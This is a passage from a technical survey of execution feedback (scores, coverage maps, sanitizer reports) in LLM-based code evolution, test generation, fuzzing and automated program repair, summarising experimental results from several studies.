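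REx's repair prompt also shows the model a test that the program failed, so these results concern how much a score helps in choosing which program to repair when the model already has some diagnostic feedback. If there is no graded score and *h* is zero for every failed program, REx can distinguish them only by how often it has tried to repair each one.

### Evolution against plain sampling at equal cost

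If scores guide an evolutionary search well, it should beat repeated sampling at the same cost. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* with two simple methods. Independent sampling asks the model for many programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling works in generations, and each prompt includes three programs from the previous generation with their scores. These are chosen at random from the programs that ran without errors, with no preference for high scores.

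The simple methods were compared mainly with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. For machine-learning competitions, the comparison was with AIDE, which was built for that purpose. The table shows the number of problems on which each simple method matched or beat the evolutionary system.

| Problems | Budget per problem | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
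|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Choosing parents by score seems to have added little on these problems. The evidence is weaker for any single mathematical problem, because Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run on each. One of the nine is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Both sampling methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, but AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a much larger budget. Beating ShinkaEvolve on this problem is therefore weak evidence of what a good search could do.

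The setup around the search often mattered more than the search method. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with its standard prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, all three methods reached a bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482. If 0.3521 was already the best bound possible under the old formulation, more feedback could not have improved it.

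Tsoukalas and colleagues made a similar comparison with budgets of hundreds of dollars per problem. Their full system, which combined evolution with a specialised theorem prover, solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. They then gave those nine to a basic agent, run as many independent copies, and it also solved them all. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two of the problems but about twice as expensive on most of the others.

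This result favors independent attempts over a shared archive, but it doesn't show that verdicts work better than diagnostic feedback, because each copy of the basic agent used Lean's error messages to revise its proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit those messages, along with better language models, for the agent's success. The comparison is also limited because the full system had solved all nine problems, so the test could not reveal a problem that only the basic agent would have solved.

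### What evolutionary runs change

The final score of an evolutionary search doesn't show how the search made progress. To study this, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs in full for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (May 2026). The runs covered four evolutionary systems, five language models, six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest tasks. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together they produced 10,672 different programs.

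In the median run, about 30% of the lines that an edit added matched a line that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted, typically five rounds before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. The main text describes the matching lines as identical, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing.

In one run, the search changed the cooling-rate parameter from 0.99992 to 0.99988, later restored the old line, then deleted and restored it again. Pelleriti and colleagues consider such cycling partly wasted effort. Some of it may be reasonable, since tuning normally involves returning to an old value after trying a worse one. But a search that repeatedly returns to the same value has probably failed to use the results of its earlier trials.

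Pelleriti and colleagues then looked at 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score. For each, they sent the same prompt to a model ten more times and evaluated the resulting programs. The new programs almost never reproduced the original, but nearly all of them ran, and their median score was 76% of the original's. The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible from the same prompt. The median doesn't quite establish this, because a new best often improves only slightly on the previous one, and a program with 76% of its score may be worse than its parent. Some of the new bests may have been due to luck, like the rare successes in repeated sampling.

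Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of search runs and asked a language model, once per program, which numerical constants were worth adjusting. They then tuned these constants, usually about six per program, by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of past trials to choose the next values to try. With only 24 evaluations per program, tuning improved 22 of the 36. Of the 15 programs they compared with the final result of the same run, 13 matched or beat it. In one geometry task, 100 rounds of evolution had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of that run reached 0.886.

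A score alone is enough for adjusting constants, since Bayesian optimisation uses only numbers. On the mathematical tasks, much of the later work in the evolutionary runs was adjusting constants, and a language model is an expensive tool for that. Something still has to write a program whose constants are worth tuning. The odds of improving the score were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm as for other edits, but tuning constants was the most common kind of edit. This study doesn't address whether diagnostic feedback would lead a model to make more structural edits.

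### When a verdict is enough

A verdict is sufficient when success is common enough for the number of trials the budget allows. If each attempt uses an amount *c* of the budget and succeeds with probability *p*, repeated sampling uses *c*/*p* on average for each success. Diagnostic feedback raises *c*, because it adds text to the prompt and often requires attempts to run one after another. It is worthwhile only if it raises *p* by a larger factor than *c*. When *p* is 20% without feedback, feedback that triples *c* is worthwhile only if it raises *p* above 60%.

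At the other extreme, almost any useful hint helps. In the machine-learning competitions, Gideoni and colleagues found that programs written in one go almost never ran without errors, often because the task description left out details of the data. They had to add a step to both sampling methods in which the model debugged each program until it ran, and they call textual feedback "evidently important" in this domain. Likewise, when Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced the language model in their basic agent with smaller ones, the agent solved none of the nine Erdős problems.

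The cost of each attempt matters as much as the success rate. Three hundred attempts cost little if each one only runs a short function. Gideoni and colleagues put the usual cost of evaluating a candidate harness at $1 to $10, so 300 attempts would cost $300 to $3,000.

Repeated sampling also depends on a reliable verdict, and increasingly so as correct candidates become rarer. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is correct and the evaluator wrongly passes 1% of the incorrect ones. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten correct ones and 100 incorrect ones will pass, so about ten out of every eleven passing candidates will be wrong.

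Real evaluators make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same candidate. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Without a reliable evaluator, extra attempts soon stop helping. With 10,000 attempts for each question in a mathematics set, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 98.4% of the questions correctly at least once. Choosing the most common answer, or using another model's ratings, found the correct answer for only about 41%.

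A noisy score causes a similar problem, because a search that keeps the best of many candidates also selects for luck. If 50 harnesses all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each answers 90 independent questions, the best will score about 62% by chance. Gideoni and colleagues saw this when they searched for harnesses to answer competition mathematics questions. The winners of every automated search lost more than 10% in accuracy on new questions, and a majority vote, which takes the most common of several answers, did better. Retesting the top fifth of the candidates with more repetitions fixed much of the problem. Independent sampling then found a harness about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

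## Coverage maps: which lines ran

A coverage map records which lines or branches of a program ran. It is the simplest feedback that points to particular lines, whereas even a reliable score doesn't show which part of the program to change. A search can use the map to reward inputs that get further into the program. It can also use the map to look for a fault, by comparing the lines that ran in failing tests with those that ran in passing tests.

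### Recording coverage

Coverage tools usually work by instrumentation: they add instructions to a program that record whenever a line or branch runs. In languages such as Python, a tool can instead have the interpreter report each line as it runs. *Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a small Python tool of this kind. It outputs a list of pairs, each containing a function name and the number of a line that ran.

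Recording which lines ran slows the program down. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2024) report in *CoverUp* that coverage.py, a common Python tool, has an overhead of up to 260%. Their own coverage tool adds almost none, which matters in a search that measures coverage thousands of times.

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that ran. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that occurred, such as an `if` condition being true or false. Suppose a function divides by `n`, but first sets `n` to 1 if it is 0. If the only test uses `n` = 0, every line runs and line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is 50%, because the condition was never false.

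In most languages, tests that take every branch also run every line. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger point out that this may not hold in Python, because an exception can end a function early and coverage tools don't record that exit as a branch. They therefore report both line and branch coverage.

A count of how many inputs took each branch can be more useful than an ordinary map, which shows only whether a branch ran. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) gives an example from a compiler for a small version of Python. An ordinary map would mark both branches of one condition as covered, but of the 822 saved test inputs that reached the condition, 798 took one branch and only 24 took the other, which controls four times as much code.

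### Partial progress through nested conditions

Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Textbooks often explain the value of coverage for fuzzing with a program that crashes on exactly one four-character input:

```c
if (s[0] == 'b')
    if (s[1] == 'a')
        if (s[2] == 'd')
            if (s[3] == '!')
                abort();
```

Each character is one byte, which has 256 possible values. A fuzzer that guesses all four at once and learns only whether the program crashed needs on average

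$$256^4 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296$$

tries. The same figure of about 4.3 billion appears in SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of course notes with a similar program.

With a coverage map, the fuzzer can rank the input `bxyz` above `good`. Neither crashes the program, but `bxyz` makes the second condition run. The fuzzer keeps `bxyz` and changes it until a new version reaches the third condition, and so on.

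| Method | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Guess all four bytes at once | 4,294,967,296 |
| Guess one byte at a time, knowing which one to change | 4 × 256 = 1,024 |
| Guess one byte at a time, choosing at random which one to change | 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 |

A real fuzzer needs more tries than the last row shows, because it keeps several inputs and doesn't always build on the best one. Even so, 4,096 is about a millionth of 4.3 billion.

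The saving in tries comes from learning where the input went wrong, which a fuzzer can do without a coverage map. *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (Gopinath, Bendrissou and colleagues, 2020) describes a fuzzer that uses no instrumentation. It needs a program that reports whether an input is valid, incomplete or already wrong. It can then try all 256 values for the next byte and keep one that the program doesn't reject, so an input of *L* bytes takes at most 256 × *L* tries. Xu and colleagues' analysis has the same difference between feedback that gives only a verdict and feedback that gives the position of the first error; here there are 256 options per step. On four of five test programs, the fuzzer reached more code than an earlier tool that used instrumentation.

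Both methods depend on the program checking one byte at a time. If it compares all four characters in a single condition, the map shows only whether the whole comparison succeeded, as in the flag problem, and the fuzzer is back to 4.3 billion tries. Gopinath and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a program reads two bytes before checking either, so the fuzzer may have to try all 65,536 pairs.

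A language model that can read the code above doesn't need a coverage map to find the four characters, because they appear in the code. Using coverage as a target should therefore help a model mostly when it is hard to tell from the code what input a branch requires.

### Locating a fault by comparing tests

The second use of coverage needs a separate map for each test, along with the test's result. Lines that run mostly in failing tests are more likely to contain the fault than lines that run mostly in passing ones. Software engineers call this spectrum-based fault localisation, after the "spectrum" of lines that each test runs. They have proposed many formulas for ranking the lines. One of the best known is the Ochiai formula, which comes from biology, where it measures how often two species occur in the same places:

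$$\text{Ochiai}(\ell) = \frac{e_f}{\sqrt{F \times (e_f + e_p)}}$$

Here *e*<sub>f</sub> is the number of failing tests that ran line ℓ, *e*<sub>p</sub> is the number of passing tests that ran it, and *F* is the total number of failing tests. The value is 1 if every failing test ran the line and no passing test did, and 0 if no failing test ran it.

The faulty median function passes its four tests on arrays of odd length and fails its two tests on arrays of even length. Its three lines get these values:

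| Line | Failing tests that ran it | Passing tests that ran it | Ochiai value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check for odd length | 2 | 4 | 2/√(2 × 6) ≈ 0.58 |
| The return for odd length | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The return for even length | 2 | 0 | 2/√(2 × 2) = 1.0 |

The formula identifies the faulty line, but the proposer still has to work out that the two indices on that line are one too high.

Localisation worked here because the function handles odd and even lengths on different lines. A programmer could also write the same faulty calculation as a single line:

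```c
return (a[n/2] + a[n/2 + (n % 2 == 0)]) / 2.0;
```

In C, the comparison in brackets equals 1 for an even length and 0 for an odd one, so this version gives the same results as the original. Now all six tests run the only line, which gets a value of 0.58. In a longer program without branches, every line would get that value, and the map would not help choose among them.

The formula also needs some passing tests. If every test fails, *e*<sub>p</sub> is zero for all lines, and every line that all the tests ran gets a value of 1. The method therefore gives the least information about candidates that pass no tests.

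When the candidate is a program meant to solve a problem, coverage is more relevant for fault localisation than as a goal, because running every line of a program doesn't make it better. But the clearest experiments on coverage feedback come from test writing, where the aim is to cover more code.

### Coverage feedback for models that write tests

In test writing, the candidate is a test, and the coverage map describes the program that the test runs. Total coverage serves as a score. A list of missed lines is diagnostic feedback, because it shows what the next test should reach.

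*CODAMOSA* (Lemieux, Inala and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, combines search-based testing with OpenAI's code model Codex. It starts with an ordinary evolutionary search, which changes Python tests at random and keeps those that reach new code. After 25 rounds without new coverage, it asks Codex to write tests for functions chosen at random, with low-coverage functions more likely to be chosen. The search then changes Codex's tests further.

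One of the 486 modules in the CodaMosa evaluation increases version numbers such as 1.2.2. Random strings almost never look like a version number, so the search alone covered only 18.4% of this module on average. Codex alone covered 64.5%, and CodaMosa, which combines the two, covered 91.8%. Across all 486 modules, CodaMosa's coverage was significantly higher than that of the search alone on 173 and lower on 10.

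Most of this gain seems to have come from what Codex knew about sensible inputs. Lemieux and colleagues looked at the 20 modules with the largest gains and found that specially formatted strings were important in 15. They also tested a version that asked Codex about randomly chosen functions instead of poorly covered ones. Choosing by coverage gave significantly better results on 50 modules and worse on 14, but most of the gains were small. Making Codex's output more varied helped more consistently, improving results on 113 modules and worsening them on 9.

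This comparison captures only part of what coverage contributed, because both versions still used coverage to detect when the search had stalled and to decide which tests to keep.

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger's CoverUp gives the model a prompt that lists the lines and branches the existing tests miss and marks them in the code. If the model's test fails, CoverUp sends back the error message. If the test runs but adds no coverage, it sends back the list of lines that are still missing. It does this at most twice before moving on.

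They ran CoverUp with GPT-4o on 425 Python modules, in three passes that each built on the tests from the previous one. It reached 60.3% combined line and branch coverage. They then removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed:

| What they removed | Change in combined coverage |
|---|---|
| Coverage information in prompts | −1.5 points |
| Extra context about the code | −7.0 points |
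| Error messages and the chance to fix errors | −16.0 points |
| All three | −26.3 points |

Coverage information contributed the least by far. The results of each pass show more clearly what it did:

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage reached, with coverage information | 49.5% | 56.7% | 60.3% |
| Coverage reached, without it | 51.0% | 56.9% | 58.8% |
| Share of new test functions that added coverage, with coverage information | 62.2% | 66.5% | 66.6% |
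| Share of new test functions that added coverage, without it | 51.4% | 28.6% | 12.2% |

After the first two passes, the version without coverage information was slightly ahead. When hardly any code has tests, almost any reasonable test reaches something new, so a list of untested lines adds little. By the third pass, only the harder code remained. The version without the list kept writing tests for code that already had them, and seven out of eight of its test functions covered nothing new. It wrote 11,222 test functions in total, compared with 7,366 for the full system.

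The main benefit was therefore less wasted work. The gap in coverage might have grown with more passes, but three passes aren't enough to tell. The experiment also removed coverage information only from the prompts. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger don't say they removed the step that picks functions with missing coverage, so the model probably still got some guidance about where to look.

Effects are larger in experiments that remove a whole feedback loop. *PILOT* (2025) describes a system that generates tests for command-line programs. When the system wrote all its tests in one attempt, without learning which functions they had reached, function coverage fell by 17.9% and branch coverage by 27.5%. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026) reports 83.4% coverage of hardware designs without feedback and 96.8% with it.

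Neither result isolates the effect of coverage feedback. The one-attempt version of PILOT removed retries along with that feedback, and the hardware experiment removed compiler errors along with it. In CoverUp, error messages helped about ten times as much as coverage information, so they may account for much of the gain in the hardware experiment too.

The kind of coverage in the prompt also affects what the model works on. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) presents a system that updates old tests after a program changes. When its developers removed branches from the guidance and kept only lines, line coverage rose slightly and branch coverage fell. They suggest that the model could then concentrate on the missing lines instead of balancing two goals.

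### Choosing candidates by the code they reach

A search can also use a coverage map without showing it to the model. *ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) evolves generators, short Python programs that produce test inputs for a larger program. A fairly small language model, CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters, rewrites parts of the generators. Its prompt contains the code and a few sentences about the task, but no results.

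In each of 50 rounds, the model produces 200 new generators. ELFuzz runs each one to produce 1,000 inputs and records the set of code locations that these inputs reach. It then keeps ten generators that together reach as much code as possible:

$$E = \underset{S \subseteq V,\ |S| = 10}{\arg\max}\ \Big|\bigcup_{G \in S} C(G)\Big|$$

where *V* is the set of available generators and *C*(*G*) is the set of locations that generator *G* reaches. Finding the exact best ten would take too long, so ELFuzz uses an approximation.

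Suppose a search can keep only two of three generators. The first reaches lines 1 to 60 of a program, the second reaches lines 1 to 58, and the third reaches lines 61 to 100. ELFuzz keeps the first and third, which together reach all 100 lines, whereas ranking the generators by line count alone would keep the first two, which together reach only 60.

Chen and colleagues tested this rule against one that keeps the ten generators with the highest totals. On seven programs, the final generators covered 6.6% to 62.5% less code under the simpler rule. Leaving out any one of the three ways the model rewrites generators had a smaller effect, at most 26.2%.

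The experiment shows that runtime detail can help a search even when the model never reads it, much as execution traces helped Krawiec and O'Reilly's genetic programming. Because the experiment compares a detailed coverage map with a coverage total, it doesn't show how a search would do without any coverage data.

### Agents that write test drivers and generators

More recent systems use agents that can read a library's source code and documentation. In *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026), agents write test drivers, or harnesses, which turn a fuzzer's raw bytes into valid calls to a library. After a trial run, one agent reads the code that the driver failed to reach and decides whether a better driver could reach it or whether the gap is unavoidable, for example because the code handles errors that cannot occur. Another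 agent then revises the driver if that seems worthwhile.

A driver can raise its total coverage by calling functions unrelated to the one under test. To avoid rewarding this, Loose and colleagues record coverage only while the driver is calling the target function. By this measure, the new drivers had a median of 26% more coverage than existing drivers from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. When coverage was recorded across the whole library, the median advantage was only 6%. On average, a driver cost $3.20 and took ten minutes to write. The drivers found three new bugs.

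The researchers did not test a version without coverage feedback, so the 26% does not show how much the feedback added. Revisions ranged from none for one library to three for another. Most of the advantage over the old drivers appeared early in the fuzzing runs, which could simply mean that the agents' first drafts were good.

Vikram removed coverage in two ways and found that agents gained little from it. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, had up to an hour to write an input generator for each of seven Java libraries. Once the generator was finished, the first experiment compared a fuzzer that used coverage to find promising inputs and change them with one that drew random inputs from the generator. Each run lasted three hours, and there were five repetitions.

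For generators written by people, coverage guidance raised branch coverage on all seven libraries, by 40% on average. For the agent's generators, the average change was between −0.1% and +2.0%, depending on the agent's version, and no version showed a statistically significant change on any library.

The average gain of 40% depends heavily on one library, Apache Commons Compress, where the gain was 229%. The other six averaged about 8%. The human-written generator for Commons Compress produced random bytes, so the fuzzer had to discover the compressed file format through coverage. The agent read the source code and wrote a generator that produced valid compressed files from the start.

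Vikram concludes that guidance adds little when the generator already contains this kind of knowledge. That explanation fits most of the libraries, but not BCEL, which reads compiled Java programs. The agent's generators for BCEL reached 54% less code than the human-written one, which left a lot of room for improvement, but coverage guidance still made no significant difference. A bad generator may never produce an input close enough to a valid one for small changes to help.

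The second experiment tested coverage feedback given while the agent was writing the generator. Two versions of the agent received a list of important conditions in the library and a count of how often the generator's inputs took each branch. A third could see the fuzzer's general statistics and the inputs, but not these counts. The version without counts had the highest coverage on three libraries, one version with counts had the highest on another three, and the other had the highest on one. The differences were often within the variation between repetitions. The versions with counts cost about $12 to $13 per generator, compared with $7.54 for the version without.

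Within a run, the agents that received counts improved their generators in 74% of cases. In one run, coverage rose by 88% after a single revision, in which the agent corrected a field that had been causing a decompressor error and made several other changes. But as Vikram acknowledges, an agent can also improve its generator by rereading the code or looking at sample inputs, so these gains may not be due to the counts.

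The study used only seven libraries and five repetitions, so it could have missed small effects. The libraries are also well known, and the model may have seen their code during training. Coverage might help more with private software, where an agent has less prior knowledge.

### Covered code that is still wrong

All these results use coverage to measure success, but a line can run and still give the wrong answer. Two tests, one with an array of length 3 and one with an array of length 4, cover every line and branch of the faulty median function. If the second test uses the array 1, 2, 3, 4 and checks only that the function returns a number, it passes, and the fault remains despite 100% coverage.

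CoverUp writes regression tests, which assume that the current code is correct and are meant to catch later mistakes. It would keep a test that expects the wrong median, 3.5, because the test would pass and add coverage, and that test would then fail if someone fixed the fault. If a test expected the correct value, 2.5, it would fail, and CoverUp would ask the model to correct the test.

Mutation testing measures more directly than coverage does whether tests detect faults. It makes small deliberate changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and counts how many of the changed versions, called mutants, cause a test to fail. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) pairs an agent that writes tests with another that writes mutants those tests miss. The test-writing agent then sees which mutants its tests missed, as well as the coverage.

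On a collection of real faults in Java programs, this system's fault detection rate was 50.2% higher than EvoSuite's and 8.6% higher than that of the best earlier method using a language model. Chang and colleagues describe its line and branch coverage as only competitive with the other methods, so better coverage doesn't seem to explain why it found so many more faults than EvoSuite.

Increasing coverage can conflict with writing better checks. Mutation feedback helps the model write better checks, but removing it from *MuMuTestUp* raised line coverage by 0.67% and branch coverage by 5.54%. Judged by coverage alone, this feedback would have seemed harmful.

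Line coverage can also miss large differences in how a program behaves. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) reports an experiment on software that translates neural networks into efficient code. Removing feedback about the compiler's behaviour reduced three measures of how varied that behaviour was by 44% to 48%, but the share of the compiler's lines that ran fell only from 14.94% to 14.79%. A line map does not record the order in which lines run or the values they run with, and both can vary widely.

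Coverage still matters for finding faults, because a test cannot reveal a fault in code it never runs. ELFuzz's inputs reached more code than those of the competing methods, and fuzzing that started from them triggered more of the faults that researchers had inserted into three large programs. On the database SQLite, it triggered 216.7% more of these faults than fuzzing that started from the inputs of GLADE, an older tool.

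## Sanitizer reports: which rule was broken and where

A coverage map shows that a line ran, but not whether it ran correctly. A sanitizer checks a program against fixed rules during execution, so it can detect some kinds of errors without a correct output to compare against.

### How AddressSanitizer works

AddressSanitizer is the most widely used sanitizer for C and C++. It catches memory errors, which these languages mostly leave unchecked. If a C program reads past the end of an array, it usually gets whatever is stored there. It may then continue with a wrong value, or crash much later in an unrelated part of the code.

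LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation describes a tool made up of checks that the compiler inserts and a library that runs with the program. Security Boulevard (2024) names shadow memory and redzones as its two building blocks. Shadow memory is a separate area that records which bytes the program may currently use. Redzones are forbidden gaps around arrays and variables, so a read just past the end of an array lands in one. When the program frees a block of memory, the library marks it as forbidden too. Before each read or write, the inserted check looks up the address in the shadow memory and stops the program if the address is forbidden.

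LLVM's example program allocates an array of 100 integers, frees it and then reads one element. The report contains:

- the kind of error, here a use of memory after the program freed it
- the operation, a read of 4 bytes
- the line, and the call stack, which lists the functions that were running at that moment
- the position of the read, 4 bytes inside a 400-byte block
- where the program allocated the block and where it freed it

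The last item matters because the code that frees a block too early may be far from the code that later reads it.

A program typically takes twice as long to run with AddressSanitizer. It also uses more memory, and LLVM's developers have seen a threefold increase in stack memory, which holds local variables. AddressSanitizer exits at the first error, partly because later reports from a program with corrupted memory could be misleading. A candidate with three separate memory errors therefore needs at least three runs to reveal them all. False alarms are rare, and LLVM's developers expect them only from some checks on containers such as C++ vectors.

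Other sanitizers check for other kinds of fault:

| Sanitizer | Faults it catches |
|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Reading or writing outside an array, using freed memory, freeing memory twice |
| LeakSanitizer | Never freeing memory that the program no longer uses |
| MemorySanitizer | Using memory before the program has stored a value in it |
| ThreadSanitizer | Data races, where parallel threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one changes it |
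| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Integer overflow, division by zero and other operations that C leaves undefined |

AddressSanitizer, MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer can't share one build of a program, so an evaluator that uses all three has to compile and run each candidate once for each sanitizer.

### The median function with two and four elements

Suppose a test calls the faulty median function on two integers, in a block of memory allocated for exactly those two. Each integer takes 4 bytes, so the block has 8. The function should average `a[0]` and `a[1]`, but it reads `a[1]` and `a[2]`, and `a[2]` doesn't exist. Without the memory addresses, the report would look roughly like this:

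```text
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
READ of size 4
    #0 in median median.c:5
    #1 in main test.c:9
located 0 bytes after 8-byte region
allocated by:
    #0 in malloc
    #1 in main test.c:7
```

"Heap-buffer-overflow" is AddressSanitizer's term for a read or write outside a block of memory that the program allocated while running. The report gives the proposer the faulty line and shows that the function read the first position after the end of the array, which must have come from `a[n/2 + 1]`.

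The report doesn't show that the other index is wrong as well. If the proposer lowers only the second index by one, the function averages `a[1]` with itself. The sanitizer no longer reports an error, but the answer is still wrong unless the two integers are equal.

When the array is 1, 2, 3, 4, the same line reads `a[2]` and `a[3]`. Both elements exist, and averaging the wrong two breaks no rule of C, so the sanitizer reports nothing even though the function returns 3.5 instead of 2.5. The same is true for every longer array of even length, so the sanitizer can detect this fault only when *n* is 2. The coverage map pointed to the line using both failing tests, but it needed the passing tests for comparison, while the sanitizer needs only one run.

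A sanitizer can also catch an error that an ordinary test misses. If the memory after the two integers happened to contain the same value as `a[0]`, the function would return the right median and the test would pass, but AddressSanitizer would still report the out-of-bounds read.

### Repairing invalid test programs

Language models can write C programs for testing compilers, but many of these programs are invalid. Some don't compile. Others compile but have undefined behavior, such as dividing by zero, so a strange result doesn't show that the compiler has a bug.

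*ReFuzzer* (Shree, Even-Mendoza and Radzik, 2025) describes a tool that repairs such programs. The tool compiles each program and runs it with sanitizers. If either step finds a problem, the tool sends the program and the error log to Llama 3.2, a small language model, and checks the corrected version. The model gets at most two attempts per program. The table shows the results for programs from three generators, on a machine with two graphics processors.

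| Generator | Programs | Valid before repair | Valid after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackBox | 8,732 | 47.0% | 96.8% |
| Fuzz4All | 8,911 | 48.5% | 96.6% |
| WhiteFox | 8,341 | 49.4% | 97.3% |

The model repaired about 94% of the invalid programs. The valid programs also reached more of the compiler. For BlackBox, the share of loop-optimisation functions covered rose from 8.3% to 21.0%.

On a machine without a graphics processor, only 55% to 81% of the programs were valid after repair. Slower hardware shouldn't make the model's corrections worse, but the 60-second limit on each repair may have cut some attempts short. These runs also covered only 192 to 285 programs per generator.

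The high rates show that a small model can use error logs to remove errors, but the task is easier than ordinary repair. ReFuzzer doesn't try to preserve what a program does, so the model can delete the offending code. Shree and colleagues also didn't test compiler errors and sanitizer warnings separately, or ask the model to correct programs without a log. Their example of a repaired program still has a shell command in an assembly block, which a compiler would normally reject, so their validity check may have been looser than their definition of validity.

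### Repairing real bugs from a report

Research on automatic repair often uses sanitizer bugs. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that sanitizer reports consistently give the type of bug, the failing test and a command to reproduce it, while reports written by people vary in detail.

Models seem more likely to repair bugs that come with such reports. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), an agent with 20 attempts per bug found a plausible patch for 73% of machine-reported bugs and 25.6% of human-reported ones. Researchers judged at least one patch valid for 43% of the machine-reported bugs and 17.9% of the human-reported ones. The two groups contained different bugs, so some of the gap may be due to easier bugs rather than better reports. The machine-reported figures also combine sanitizer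 reports with other automatic ones.

*PATCHAGENT* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the value of the report itself. Its agent receives a sanitizer report and the source code of a C or C++ project. It can view code, look up definitions and test its patches. A patch counts as successful if the project compiles, passes its tests and no longer crashes on the input that caused the original crash. With GPT-4o, the agent repaired 78% of 178 bugs.

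Before the model sees a report, the system removes memory addresses and other clutter, recalculates sizes and offsets, explains technical terms and adds repair suggestions. When Yu and colleagues turned off this processing in a test on 75 bugs, the number repaired fell from 58 to 48. The loss was largest for errors such as using freed memory, where the number repaired fell from seven to three out of 11.

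The agent still had the raw report in this test, so the experiment measures how much the presentation of a report matters, not what happens without one. It also can't separate the effect of removing clutter from the effect of adding explanations and suggestions. But it shows that a model may fail to use information already in its prompt.

More runtime evidence doesn't always help once the model has a sanitizer report. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 a description of each bug. For 25 bugs in C and C++ projects, the description included an AddressSanitizer trace. They then repeated the experiment with the crashing input added. With or without the input, the agent stopped 23 of the 25 crashes, and nine of its patches passed the tests the developers had written for their own fix.

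Adding the crashing example raised the share of crashes stopped from 69.4% to 95.2% for 62 Go bugs whose descriptions came from written bug reports and advisories. These examples were short programs that showed which function failed and how to call it. Most of the C and C++ inputs were binary files, which a model can't easily read. Le and colleagues suggest that the sanitizer's trace had already located the fault in those cases. Since 23 of 25 crashes were already stopped, there was little room for improvement on that measure, but there was plenty on the developers' tests.

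Being able to check a patch made more difference. Without instructions for building and testing the C and C++ projects, the agent stopped 18 of the 25 crashes, down from 23, and seven of its patches passed the developers' tests, down from nine. *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports 46 repairs when a model could use feedback to revise its patches, compared with 26 when it had to submit its first patch. That difference combines the effects of feedback and extra attempts.

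### Where the damage appears and where it began

A sanitizer reports the operation that broke a rule, but an earlier mistake may have caused the failure. Yu and colleagues give an example from wasm3, an interpreter for WebAssembly programs. One function looks up an instruction in a table and returns its address without checking that the instruction's number is within the table. If it isn't, AddressSanitizer stops the program later, when the calling function reads from that address.

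The faulty function doesn't appear in the call stack, because it had already finished. But the report does show that the bad address is 88 bytes after the end of a particular table, which is a clue to the cause. A human expert traced the address back to the lookup function, then noticed this clue and made the function check that the instruction's number was within the table. A basic agent with the same report never looked up that function or mentioned the table, and it put an incorrect check in the calling function. When the researchers restarted the agent, it kept producing similar patches.

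The distance can be much greater. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler translates a program into simpler instructions, which a separate part of mruby then runs. If a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array, but because of a wrong constant it sometimes doesn't. The part that runs the instructions then treats an ordinary value as an array and crashes.

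The sanitizer's report shows only the code that runs the instructions, although the fault is in the compiler. An agent added a check where the program crashed, which prevented the crash for that kind of call. Similar calls could still crash because other functions that read arguments had no such check. Even with the check, the program would silently use the wrong arguments if the first one happened to be an array.

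The reported functions are often a good place to start. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study of Firefox in which about 60% of fixes changed a function on the crash's call stack. But agents seem to rely on the call stack even when it is misleading. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of patches by OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the call stack. For the 92 bugs whose original fix was elsewhere, the share was still 64%.

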